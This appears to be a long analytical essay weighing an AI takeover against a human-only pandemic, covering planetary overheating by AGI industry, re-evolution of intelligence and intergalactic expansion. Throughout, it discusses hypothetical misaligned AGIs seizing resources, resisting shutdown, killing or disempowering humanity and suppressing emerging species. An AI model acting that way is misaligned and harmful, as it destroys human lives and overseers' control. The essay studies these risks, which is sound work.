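Vermeer compares nuclear war to the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. He says that even if an AI targeted the most flammable places on Earth, it would produce less ash than the impact did. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) reports that the impact killed about 75% of species, and that among land animals heavier than 25 kilograms only a few cold-blooded species survived. But around 90% of bony fish species survived, and creatures in the deep ocean were hardly affected. If a nuclear winter killed in the same pattern, it would threaten chimpanzees, which usually weigh more than 25 kilograms, but many smaller animals would have a good chance of surviving.

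A human pathogen would spare nearly all other species, even if it also infected other apes. But engineered organisms with a much wider range of hosts, such as mirror bacteria, could do far more damage.

Extreme geoengineering would be the worst of the three for wildlife. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, cite estimates that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause global biodiversity to collapse, and that 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, such as humans, chimpanzees and whales. Heat that left no refuge for humans would probably leave none for most other large land animals. However, bacteria and deep-sea animals could survive until the greenhouse gases were gone, which would take hundreds or thousands of years. Earth would still have hundreds of millions of habitable years left.

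None of the three methods RAND examined would be likely to sterilise the planet. If the AI stopped running afterwards, the catastrophe would end human civilisation but not the possibility of future life, even if it did terrible harm to other species.

### How industry could overheat the planet

An AGI that kept running would be a longer-lasting danger, because its machines might heat the planet over centuries. If it built more and more factories and computers powered by fusion, nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. A planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become hotter to radiate more.

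We can calculate how much industry this would take from the figures that Balbi and Lingam use. Sunlight at Earth's distance delivers 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, this comes to 340 watts, and Earth reflects about 30% of it. The remaining 238 watts fall on each of the planet's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so Earth absorbs

238 × 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 W

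Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives

1.8 × 10^17 Wh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 2 × 10^13 W

The Sun heats Earth about 6,000 times as much as human energy use does. Energy use would have to double about 12.6 times to heat Earth as much as the Sun does.

If it did, the planet would have to get rid of twice as much heat as it does now. The power that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the power raises the temperature by the fourth root of 2, or about 19%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 K (−18 °C), which scientists call its effective temperature. The new effective temperature would be

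255 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K (30 °C)

The surface is warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat. If the average surface temperature rose in the same proportion, it would go from 15 °C to about 69 °C. The real figure would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

Most animals would be in danger well before then. The table applies the same method to the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss. The last column assumes growth of 2% a year, the average since the start of the industrial era.

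| Surface warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses | 500 times | 9.0 | 320 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for placental mammals | 1,100 times | 10.1 | 350 |
| 42 °C | Earth starts to lose its oceans to space | 4,300 times | 12.1 | 420 |
| 54 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,000 times | 12.6 | 440 |

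The result depends much more on the rate of growth than on the exact starting point. At 1% a year, waste heat would take nearly 900 years to match the sunlight. If machines that build other machines doubled the AGI's energy use every year, it would take less than 13 years. Using energy more efficiently would not help for long, because producing a tenth as much heat for the same work would allow only about three more doublings.

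Waste heat is a negligible problem today. It adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have released. It would become deadly only if the AGI got its energy from fusion or from sunlight collected in space, and if growth on Earth did not stop.

Solar panels on the ground would cause less warming, because they mostly use sunlight that would have heated the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, they would collect over 8,000 times as much power as humanity uses now and warm the surface by about 27 °C. That warming would probably not make the oceans escape into space, but the panels would block all sunlight from reaching plants.

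An AGI would also have reasons to stop before the planet became that hot. Its computers would be harder to cool, and it could move its factories into space, where their waste heat wouldn't warm Earth. Balbi and Lingam list slower growth, expansion into space and collapse among the ways a technological species might avoid overheating its planet. A single AGI that planned ahead might well choose one of the first two. Several AGIs competing for power might not, even if they all preferred a cooler planet, because any that slowed down could lose to the others.

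An unambitious AI might use only a few gigawatts, and would then do little harm to the climate. But in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives good reason to doubt that every AI would stay that small. He argues that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel would consider it a failure and build another, and that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it.

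### How hard it is to kill everything

Some organisms would survive conditions that would kill every mammal. Sloan and colleagues wanted to know how often an astronomical event would sterilise a planet like Earth, so they considered what would kill tardigrades, eight-legged animals usually less than a millimetre long. Tardigrades can survive a few minutes at 150 °C, decades at −20 °C, the vacuum of space and a radiation dose of more than 5,000 grays, around a thousand times what would kill a person.

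Since tardigrades also live in the deep sea, Sloan and colleagues assumed that killing them all would mean heating the entire ocean by about 100 °C. Earth's oceans weigh 1.35 × 10^21 kilograms, and each kilogram takes 4,184 joules to warm by one degree, so the energy needed is

1.35 × 10^21 × 4,184 × 100 ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 J

Very few events could supply that much energy. Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are heavy enough, and Sloan and colleagues put the chance of such an impact at no more than about one in 100,000 per billion years. A supernova would have to be about 30 times closer than the nearest star other than the Sun.

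An AGI's industry would have much more time to heat the Earth than an asteroid does. If it produced as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, it would release 5.6 × 10^26 joules in about 150 years. That would not boil the oceans, because most of the heat would escape into space as the planet warmed. To keep the surface 100 °C hotter than today, the industry would have to produce about 2.3 times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, a little over one more doubling. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which evaporating water traps heat and so evaporates more water, could make this easier. Sloan and colleagues estimated that it might reduce the energy needed for sterilisation by a factor of about a hundred.

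Tardigrades are a better benchmark for a sudden disaster than for a slow one. They survive extreme heat only briefly, while dried out and dormant, and could not feed or breed on a planet that stayed that hot. Some microbes grow in near-boiling water and others live far underground, so they would probably be the last to die. If only these microbes survived, life on Earth would continue without animals.

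No microbe could survive if a misaligned AGI took Earth apart for materials, as in Bostrom's story of the calculating machine. But overcoming Earth's gravity to do this would take more than 2 × 10^32 joules, which is about as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 60 million years, or as the Sun emits in a week. The AGI would probably have to surround the Sun with collectors first, and by then it could use the asteroids and several other planets instead.

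### Why an AGI might spare life anyway

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI with no concern for sentient life would destroy all sentient life from Earth. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and it would have reason not to leave intelligent opponents behind.

Christiano disagreed in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that these motives were too weak to settle the matter. He thought harvesting the biosphere would speed up a powerful AI's growth only slightly. Killing most people might help a weak AI win a war, but a powerful one could use less than a trillionth of its resources on security and keep the chance of people ever seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion.

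Christiano thought it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate than that people would die because an AI had enclosed the Sun. But he guessed that keeping Earth habitable for people would delay the AI by only something like a month. That is less than a trillionth of a future that lasts 100 billion years, as in Nikola's model. With so short a delay, even a very weak preference by the AI for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would matter more than the resources at stake.

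Yudkowsky agrees that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. He points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need only 800 gigawatts, or about five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he expects that an AI that doesn't care about humans would refuse to give up even that much, as in his comparison with Arnault. He and Christiano therefore mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to care at all.

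Christiano called the relevant trait kindness, meaning a willingness to spend some resources on what weaker creatures want. He thought humanity would collectively spend far more than a millionth of its resources this way, and that AIs might be a little kind too. He still thought that someone worried about their own fate under a misaligned AI could reasonably put their chance of death at about 50%, partly because the AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with their survival.

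The same uncertainty applies to other species. An AI with a slight interest in wildlife might also have a slight interest in using Earth for something else, and the stronger of the two could determine what happened to the whole planet. For example, it might prefer to replace the whales in the oceans with some other arrangement of matter. A weak preference for life would protect other species only if the AI had no stronger preference for using the same place differently.

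In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AIs, lists other ways it could go wrong. An impatient AI might not accept even a short delay. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to slow down, so any one of them would lose a substantial share of its resources by sparing people. Or an AI might make a mistake. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would care less about distant gains and be more willing to make a deal.

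The race seems the most serious of these dangers for wildlife. An AI that has already won gives up very little by sparing other life, but an AI may have to give up a lot to do so during the few years when the outcome is still in doubt. A climate ruined in those years would not recover just because the winner cared about other life.

Trade might not protect us from a misaligned AGI. Some people hope it would, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky replies that this principle didn't save horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its hay. Similarly, an AGI might get more from a hectare of land than anyone living there could offer in exchange. Wild animals can't offer anything in trade, so they would benefit from it only if someone else,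 such as another AI or an alien civilisation, were willing to pay for their survival.

An AGI might also keep life for study. Four billion years of evolution have produced an enormous number of working molecules and behaviours, which would be hard to recreate once destroyed. But the AGI could scan the genomes, freeze some samples and keep a few animals in tanks. This would preserve most of the information using a small fraction of the resources a living planet needs, but it would not leave an ecosystem in which anything new could evolve.

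These arguments also apply unequally to people and other species. Soares's worry about clever antagonists is a reason for an AGI to kill people, but not crows or octopuses, at least for now. A misaligned AGI that killed humanity to prevent resistance might leave other species alone. But a misaligned AGI trained on human writing would probably have learned more concern for people than for beetles. It could keep people alive in sealed habitats with artificial food while its industry overheated everything outside.

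### Wildlife under an AGI's rule

Even an AGI that preserved wildlife might prevent another civilisation from arising. Crows and octopuses could live as they do now for hundreds of millions of years, because the AGI could stop a tool-making species early in its development without harming many animals. It might only have to move a promising population away from the materials its members were using, or change a few of their genes.

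*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar future for people. An AI with a large enough advantage could use a small part of its resources to ensure that humanity survived within a fixed allowance, if it cared enough not to let humanity die out. Training on human writing might give an AI that much concern. The essay compares this concern with how people would feel about an octopus civilisation that already existed. They probably wouldn't want it to go extinct, but they might not want to share the planet equally with it either.

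If octopuses built cities after humanity was gone, such an AGI might leave them alone as long as they stayed on Earth. Their lives could be rich, but the AGI would decide how large their civilisation could become. An AGI that valued life a little less might prefer to stop them at the start, when it would have to kill or restrain far fewer thinking beings.

How bad this would be depends on what someone hoped the future would contain. Anyone who cares mainly about animals would think a living planet far better than a dead one, unless they think most wild lives are bad. For someone who hopes a civilisation will fill the galaxies with good lives, the reserve would save almost nothing. In Nikola's model, the loss would still be close to 100%, because one planet is a negligible part of the reachable universe.

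The reserve would also last only as long as the AGI cared about it. The methods that could preserve a wish for paperclips over millions of years could also preserve a liking for forests, but the AGI would have to apply them to a minor preference as well as its main goal. If it did, the animals might even outlive the biosphere left behind by a pathogen that killed only humans, because an AGI that could build collectors in space could also build a sunshade against the brightening Sun.

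## Would intelligence evolve again if only people died?

If intelligence almost never evolves, a pathogen that kills only humans is nearly as final as an AGI takeover. Harling supposed a 30% chance that intelligence would evolve again after the pathogen, and Nikola treated its return as certain, but neither had much biological evidence.

### How long Earth has left

The Sun brightens as it ages, and in 1.1 billion years it will be about 10% brighter than it is now. Plants may die from a lack of carbon dioxide before the heat kills them. Rain carries carbon dioxide out of the air and reacts with rock, and rivers wash the carbon into the sea, where it ends up in limestone. Volcanoes put carbon dioxide back. Warmth speeds up the reaction with rock, so a brighter Sun leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, which limits the warming.

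Trees, wheat and most other plants cannot survive when carbon dioxide falls below 30 to 100 parts per million, compared with about 280 before the industrial era. Maize and many tropical grasses concentrate the gas inside their leaves and can survive on less than 10. Once they die too, most large land animals have nothing to eat. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that land plants had only another 100 million years left. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) lists eleven later estimates, from 500 million to 1.3 billion years.

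Animals also need oxygen, which comes from photosynthesis. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of the air, oceans and crust about 400,000 times, starting 600 million years ago and varying assumptions such as the amount of volcanic gas. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with something like today's atmosphere and continued them into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. The collapse is so abrupt that a threshold of 10% gives almost the same date. When they held the Sun's brightness constant, the long-term decline disappeared.

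A species that needs fire would run out of time sooner. People can't live permanently on less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88%, according to figures that Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) collected in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Oxygen would fall below both levels before reaching 10%, so the last billion years with breathable air might include a long period in which nobody could smelt metal.

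Graham and colleagues are more optimistic about plants. Most recent data suggest that the reaction with rock depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed, so carbon dioxide should fall more slowly. Plant roots also fill the soil with carbon dioxide, which helps to dissolve rock. As plants weaken, less rock dissolves, so carbon dioxide in the air stops falling and even rises for a while. In this version plants survive until they overheat, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now, rather than starving first.

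That figure depends on a generous heat limit of 65 °C, where most earlier studies used 50 °C. The higher limit comes from a grass that grows near hot springs and can stand such heat only when a fungus in its roots carries a particular virus. With the older limit, plants would die out a few hundred million years sooner. More importantly, large mammals would have died out long before the planet's average temperature reached 65 °C, except perhaps near the poles or on high mountains. Graham and colleagues also held oxygen at today's level, so they can't rule out a future in which grass still grows but animals suffocate. But Ozaki and Reinhard used the older assumptions about rock, and a slower loss of carbon dioxide would presumably delay the loss of oxygen too.

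A reasonable working estimate is that Earth will remain habitable for large air-breathing animals for another billion years, though this could be off by several hundred million years either way.

### Carter's hard steps

Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which will stay habitable for only about another billion. It is odd that these two timescales are so close, because biology has little to do with the physics of stars. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed this in 1983. If intelligence usually evolves quickly, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. If it usually takes about as long as a planet stays habitable, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late, as Earth did. Carter chose the third explanation.

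He suggested that our history included some *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that their expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. Suppose there are *n* of them, each with the same small chance λ of happening per billion years. The chance that one happens within a time *t* is about λt, and the chance that all *n* happen in order is about

(λt)ⁿ / n!

On the rare planet where all *n* steps happen within the habitable lifetime *L*, the chance that they have finished by time *t* is (t/L)ⁿ. On average they finish at nL/(n + 1), which leaves L/(n + 1) of habitable time. Dividing the time taken by the time left gives an estimate of *n*.

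Earth has had liquid water for about 4.4 billion years. The estimated number of hard steps is 4.4 if one billion years remain for life, and 2.4 if 1.86 billion remain. In 1983 Carter proposed only one or two, because he thought life might last for the five billion years that the Sun would keep burning steadily. Graham and colleagues take the estimate of 2.4 as a hint that intelligence is less rare than some people have argued, but they add that there is no limit to how improbable a single step can be.

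After a pathogen that killed only humans, evolution would not have to repeat every hard step. Mills and colleagues surveyed the hard steps that other writers have proposed. The most popular are the origin of life, photosynthesis that makes oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The results of the first four would survive, but every list in the survey also includes the origin of humans. Someone who believed in four hard steps could still expect intelligence to return quickly if they thought all four came before the apes.

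If a disaster left only bacteria, intelligence might not have time to evolve again. The five candidates came about 840 million years apart on average, so repeating the last three at that pace would take 2.5 billion years, longer than Earth will remain habitable. Evolution might be faster the second time if part of the first wait was for oxygen, which is now in the air.

### What our own history can't show

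We can't use the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth to estimate how likely it is to evolve, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, worked out how much this selection effect matters. They considered four transitions: life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For any set of average waiting times, they calculated the probability of the dates in the fossil record and divided it by the probability that all four transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable. They divided because observers exist only where all four happened in time. They found that this corrected probability never shrinks to zero, however long the assumed waits.

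A simplified version for the last step alone shows how large the correction is. Earth's air has had enough oxygen for humans for about 400 million years, and suppose it has another billion to go. If intelligence takes *T* billion years to appear on average, the probability density for its appearing when it did is

(1/T) × e^(−0.4/T)

and the correction divides this by 1 − e^(−1.4/T), the chance that it appears at all in the 1.4 billion years available.

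| Average wait (billion years) | Before correction | After correction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the date we evolved fits an average wait of half a billion years 90 times better than one of 100 billion. After it, the advantage is only 1.3 to 1, so the date is almost no help in telling whether the typical wait is long or extremely long. It is evidence against very short waits, because if intelligence usually took 100 million years to evolve, some earlier animal would probably have evolved it before us.

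So the answer depends heavily on what someone believed beforehand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave equal weight to every power of ten. This favours long waits, though it sounds neutral, because there are many more powers of ten above Earth's lifetime than the dates allow below it. If we spread our belief about how long the last step takes this way, from 100 million to a billion billion years, and update it on the simplified model, the chance that intelligence returns within a billion years is about 13%. Adding another ten powers of ten at the top halves that chance without any new evidence.

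They defend such long waits by pointing out how many combinations might have to be tried at random. A chain of 300 protein units could fold in more than 10^285 ways, and before life began there was no natural selection to guide the search. This is a good reason to think the origin of life might be fantastically improbable, but a weaker reason to think intelligence is unlikely to evolve again from other animals, because natural selection has been shaping animal brains for hundreds of millions of years. Language would be an exception if it needed several mutations that were useless until they came together. Some linguists think it arose suddenly, in something like this way, while others think selection built it up gradually, as it did the eye.

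### Whether the environment set the clock

Carter said it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that people who study Earth's distant past can easily think of one. For about the first half of the planet's history, there was almost no oxygen in the air. Oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, so people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its existence. On this view, there may be no hard steps. Each kind of organism appeared reasonably soon after the environment allowed it, and humans appeared late because the conditions we need did not exist earlier.

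The astrophysicist Mario Livio had already questioned Carter's premise that the biological and astronomical timescales are independent. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, he argued that the match between the two need not mean that civilisations are extremely rare, because a planet's star may influence how fast its environment changes.

Defenders of hard steps point out that the big transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. One is that the evidence of other occurrences has disappeared. The ancestor of all green plants acquired photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately, perhaps 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic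 species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

The other explanation is that the first species to succeed keeps the others out. Humans may have driven the Neanderthals extinct and occupied the niche so completely that no other ape could enter it. If so, we are partly responsible for our apparent uniqueness, and a pathogen that removed us would reopen the niche. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is a loose precedent, since mammals' brains grew larger as they spread into the niches the dinosaurs had left.

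This explanation works better for the last 300,000 years than for the 400 million before them. Throughout those 400 million years, there was enough oxygen for large, clever land animals and there were no humans to stop them, yet no species is known to have built a fire. South America and Australia were each cut off from the other continents for tens of millions of years without producing a species that did. Mills and colleagues mention that an industrial civilisation from the distant past might have left no recognisable trace, but so far there is no evidence that one existed.

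They don't claim to have disproved hard steps. They propose testing this by looking for oxygen on Earth-like planets around other stars, where it should be common if the environment determines how quickly life evolves. Even from a clear result, we would learn more about photosynthesis than about the last step. The case against hard steps seems strongest for the early transitions, which a pathogen wouldn't undo.

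### The chimpanzees' head start

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, thinks intelligence would be fairly likely to evolve again after a disease that killed only humans. Chimpanzees share an ancestor with us that lived only a few million years ago, and he thinks they are well placed to evolve as we did. If they died too, more distant relatives would remain. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the opposing point that technological intelligence arose only once among all the species that have ever lived.

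Evidence from other animals gives Shulman's view some support. Crows make tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems even though the last ancestor they shared with us was probably something like a small worm. Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals. The octopus is especially good evidence because our existence didn't depend on octopuses becoming clever, so the selection effect that spoils the evidence from our own lineage doesn't apply to theirs.

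But this kind of cleverness is already useful to octopuses, and that doesn't mean they are on their way to writing. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are more likely to be endangered, because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without much of a brain. Intelligence is one of many ways to survive, and evolution has no tendency to return to it just because it worked once.

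Shulman and MacAskill could both be right. Chimpanzees already have hands, social lives and large brains, so they could evolve to build a second civilisation relatively quickly, but that doesn't show that they would. Their ancestors have had exactly as long as ours since the two lines separated, and chimpanzees still don't make fire. If civilisation depended on a long run of favourable accidents, chimpanzees could be 99% of the way there in anatomy and nearly all of the unlikely events might still have to happen.

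### The chance of a second try

Suppose a new technological species is equally likely to appear in any year, with an average wait of *T*, on a planet with *R* years left. The chance that one appears in time is

P = 1 − exp(−R/T)

The last column below assumes that the new species would do as well as humans and that a misaligned AGI leaves nothing. A pathogen then destroys only 1 − P of what the AGI destroys.

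| Average wait | Chance in 1 billion years | Chance in 1.86 billion years | AGI's loss compared with pathogen's (1 billion years left) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion years | 86% | 98% | 7.4 times |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 17% | 1.1 times |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% | 1.01 times |

Disagreement about how long plants will last matters much less than disagreement about *T*, because even with nearly twice as much time, re-evolution remains unlikely if the average wait is 10 billion years. Someone who thought the three waits equally likely would put the chance of a second try within a billion years at about 32%, close to Harling's guess. They would conclude that the AGI is about one and a half times as bad as the human-only pathogen. Almost all of that 32% comes from the first row, so the case for treating AGI as much worse than the pathogen depends on giving serious weight to the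 possibility that intelligence evolves easily.

The formula treats every year alike, which probably overstates the chance that intelligence evolves in the distant future. If chimpanzees have a head start, most of the chance may fall within the next few tens of millions of years. Late in Earth's habitable life, an intelligent species would have to evolve as the heat worsened and vegetation thinned.

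### A second industrial society

Intelligence may not be enough for civilisation to arise again. *Homo sapiens* lived for about 290,000 years before anyone farmed. People then took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years after the last ice age, which suggests that it depended on the climate rather than on a rare accident. Industry is harder to judge because it began in one place and spread so fast that nobody else had time to invent it separately.

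It also began with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of that. More than a century's supply remains at today's rate of use, but a lot of it lies deep underground. Early steam engines burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, so a society without shallow coal might struggle to get started. Chimpanzees' descendants who reached that stage after five million years would find the seams roughly as we left them. A species that came 300 million years later might have new ones, since much of today's coal is about that old.

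A lack of coal would probably slow industry but not prevent it. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and water wheels powered many early factories. Wood grows back, though making charcoal on a large scale takes a great deal of forest. We have mined the richest surface ores, but the metal is still on the planet, and for a while the ruins of cities might be better sources of it than the original ores were.

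Other species would face other obstacles. Octopuses can't light fires under water, so they would have to leave the sea or find another way to smelt metal. Most of them also live only a year or two and never meet their parents, which makes it hard to pass on what they learn.

All of this lowers the odds. If a new intelligent species had a 50% chance of ever industrialising, the 86% in the most hopeful row of the table would fall to 43%, and the AGI would be about 1.8 times as bad as the pathogen instead of 7.4 times.

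### Whether a second species would repeat our risks

A new civilisation might get as far as we have and then build a misaligned AGI too. Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be "systematically self-undermining". People took about 290,000 years to develop farming, but only about 10,000 more to build nuclear weapons. Horseshoe crabs, by contrast, have never endangered their own species. Klotz thinks the danger comes from intelligence itself, because the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results, and that even a well-aligned AGI would therefore have the same problem.

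This argument rests on one species, which has not yet destroyed itself. It shows that the means of self-destruction can arrive soon after civilisation, but not that species generally use them. Klotz presents the general claim as a possibility. But part of the danger wouldn't depend on who built the AI, because Omohundro's reasons for expecting an AI to resist shutdown and gather resources would apply equally if another species, such as crows, had built it.

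But if every technological species faces the same danger, humanity's own future is also worth less. As in Thorstad's model, where the risk per century never falls, both losses shrink, but the AGI remains about 1.4 times as bad as the pathogen on Harling's figures. The ratio would change only if we had reason to think the second species would be more or less reckless than we are.

Another intelligent species might handle AI better or worse than humans. Without cheap coal, it might industrialise slowly and have more time to think, but it might also be more quarrelsome than we are. People could leave it a warning, perhaps on the Moon, where there is no weather to erase it. But any species able to collect the warning would already have something like the rockets of 1969, which humans had only a few decades before powerful AI.

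How civilisations fail also matters, because Earth may have time for more than one. Suppose that new technological species arise every half a billion years on average, that each has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety, and that a billion years remain. If every failure kills only the species responsible, others can try, and the chance that one eventually succeeds is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 1/0.5), or 63%. If every failure leaves an AGI that blocks successors, only the first species gets an attempt, and the chance of success is 43%, half of the 86% chance that at least one species arises in that time.

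Easy re-evolution would also be some evidence that AGI is easy to build. If unguided mutation and selection can repeatedly produce general intelligence, engineers working towards that goal should be able to produce it too. The possibility of re-evolution would then raise the priority of AI for two reasons, because other causes of extinction would be less final and AGI would be more likely to arrive soon. Shulman and Bostrom examined this kind of argument in 2012, including the difficulty that we would observe that our own intelligence had evolved however unlikely that was. Evidence from crows and octopuses partly avoids this difficulty because their intelligence evolved separately from ours.

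The second effect is probably small by now, since AI progress is much better evidence of how hard AGI is than crows are. AI can also be evidence about evolution. If fairly simple training methods produce general intelligence in machines, perhaps it doesn't need a very unlikely combination of genes. But today's language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and chimpanzees would have to begin without any.

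## Would the damage reach beyond Earth?

Even if intelligence never evolves again on Earth, a civilisation from another planet might one day settle the galaxies that humanity would have used. A pathogen on Earth couldn't stop that civilisation, but an AGI that spread from galaxy to galaxy might get there first, and it might also destroy planets where life was still evolving. How much this adds to the harm of a takeover depends on how far machines can travel and whether there is life elsewhere.

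### Crossing to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a machine to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that engineers will eventually manage anything nature already does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. Because an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns, they thought a 30-gram machine, including its AI, could land on an asteroid, spread out solar panels, extract what it needed from the rock and build copies of itself. The machine might have to be much heavier, since a cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself.

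A launcher at home would accelerate the probes, so they wouldn't need fuel for the departure. They would need it to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg used the rocket equation for speeds close to that of light:

Δv = c × tanh[q × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the probe's mass at launch and m₁ is the mass that arrives. The factor q measures how much push the fuel gives. It is 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.040 for nuclear fission. The table gives the launch mass needed to deliver 30 grams.

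| Speed (share of light speed) | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

They settled on a 15-tonne fusion probe for 80% of light speed. Its energy of motion would be

0.667 × 15,000 kg × (3 × 10^8 m/s)² ≈ 9 × 10^20 J

Humanity uses that much energy in about 17 months, so launching even one probe is far beyond us. But the Sun emits it in less than three millionths of a second. In six hours, the period in the paper's title, the Sun emits enough to launch about nine billion such probes if the launcher wastes no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a few billion galaxies are within reach, so this would be several probes for each. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy by a further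 factor of a hundred or a thousand, according to a figure quoted in the forum post *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*.

After landing, a probe would build more probes and send them to the other stars in its galaxy. Even slow ships could settle the whole disc of the Milky Way in 50 million to a billion years.

Nobody has built any of this. Armstrong and Sandberg thought the least cautious assumption in their design was that a fission rocket could reach 90% of its theoretical efficiency. Restarting a probe may be harder still, since it would have to switch on after millions or billions of years and build a factory from an unexamined asteroid. Dust would also destroy some probes on the way. But the sender could launch many copies, and only one has to work in each galaxy.

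An AGI confined to Earth could not reach other galaxies. One that had already surrounded the Sun with collectors could start spreading to all of them using the energy collected in six hours, so expanding would be worthwhile for almost any goal that more resources would help it achieve. The fourth premise of the case against a misaligned AGI, that it would expand, therefore depends mostly on whether it builds the collectors.

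### The edge of what anything from Earth can reach

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a probe that set off today would never reach most of the galaxies we can see. Ord described this limit in his 2021 paper *The Edges of Our Universe*. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) cites Ord's figure that the region we can affect has about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe.

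More than 95% of the observable universe is safe from anything that happens on Earth, including a misaligned AGI. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, measured by where its galaxies are now, but effects from Earth can reach only those within about 16.5 billion light years. That is 36% of the radius, and so about 4.5% of the volume.

Slower probes could reach less of the region. If they stop often to refuel and regain speed, the distance they can cover is proportional to their speed, and the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. At 80% of light speed they could reach 51% of the region, and at half of light speed about 13%.

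Delay would also cause a larger loss than Nikola's model implies. The edge of the reachable region moves inwards by about one light year every year. If a new species took half a billion years to evolve after the pathogen, the radius would shrink from 16.5 to 16.0 billion light years and the volume by about 9%. Under Nikola's formula, the same delay gives a loss of only half a per cent. A second civilisation from Earth could still reach most of what we could have reached, but a species that took ten billion years to appear on another planet could reach only a small part of it.

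### Whether anyone is there

If people could one day travel between galaxies, earlier civilisations could have done so already. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that travellers from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. Yet nobody has found a trace of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. According to a comment on Armstrong and Sandberg's paper quoted by SciTechDaily, intergalactic travel makes the paradox tougher "by a factor of billions", because a general reluctance to expand could explain the absence only if every civilisation in all those galaxies had shared it.

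Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that we should not be surprised to see no sign of other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilisation lasts. They enter one best guess for each factor, so the result is a single number that doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

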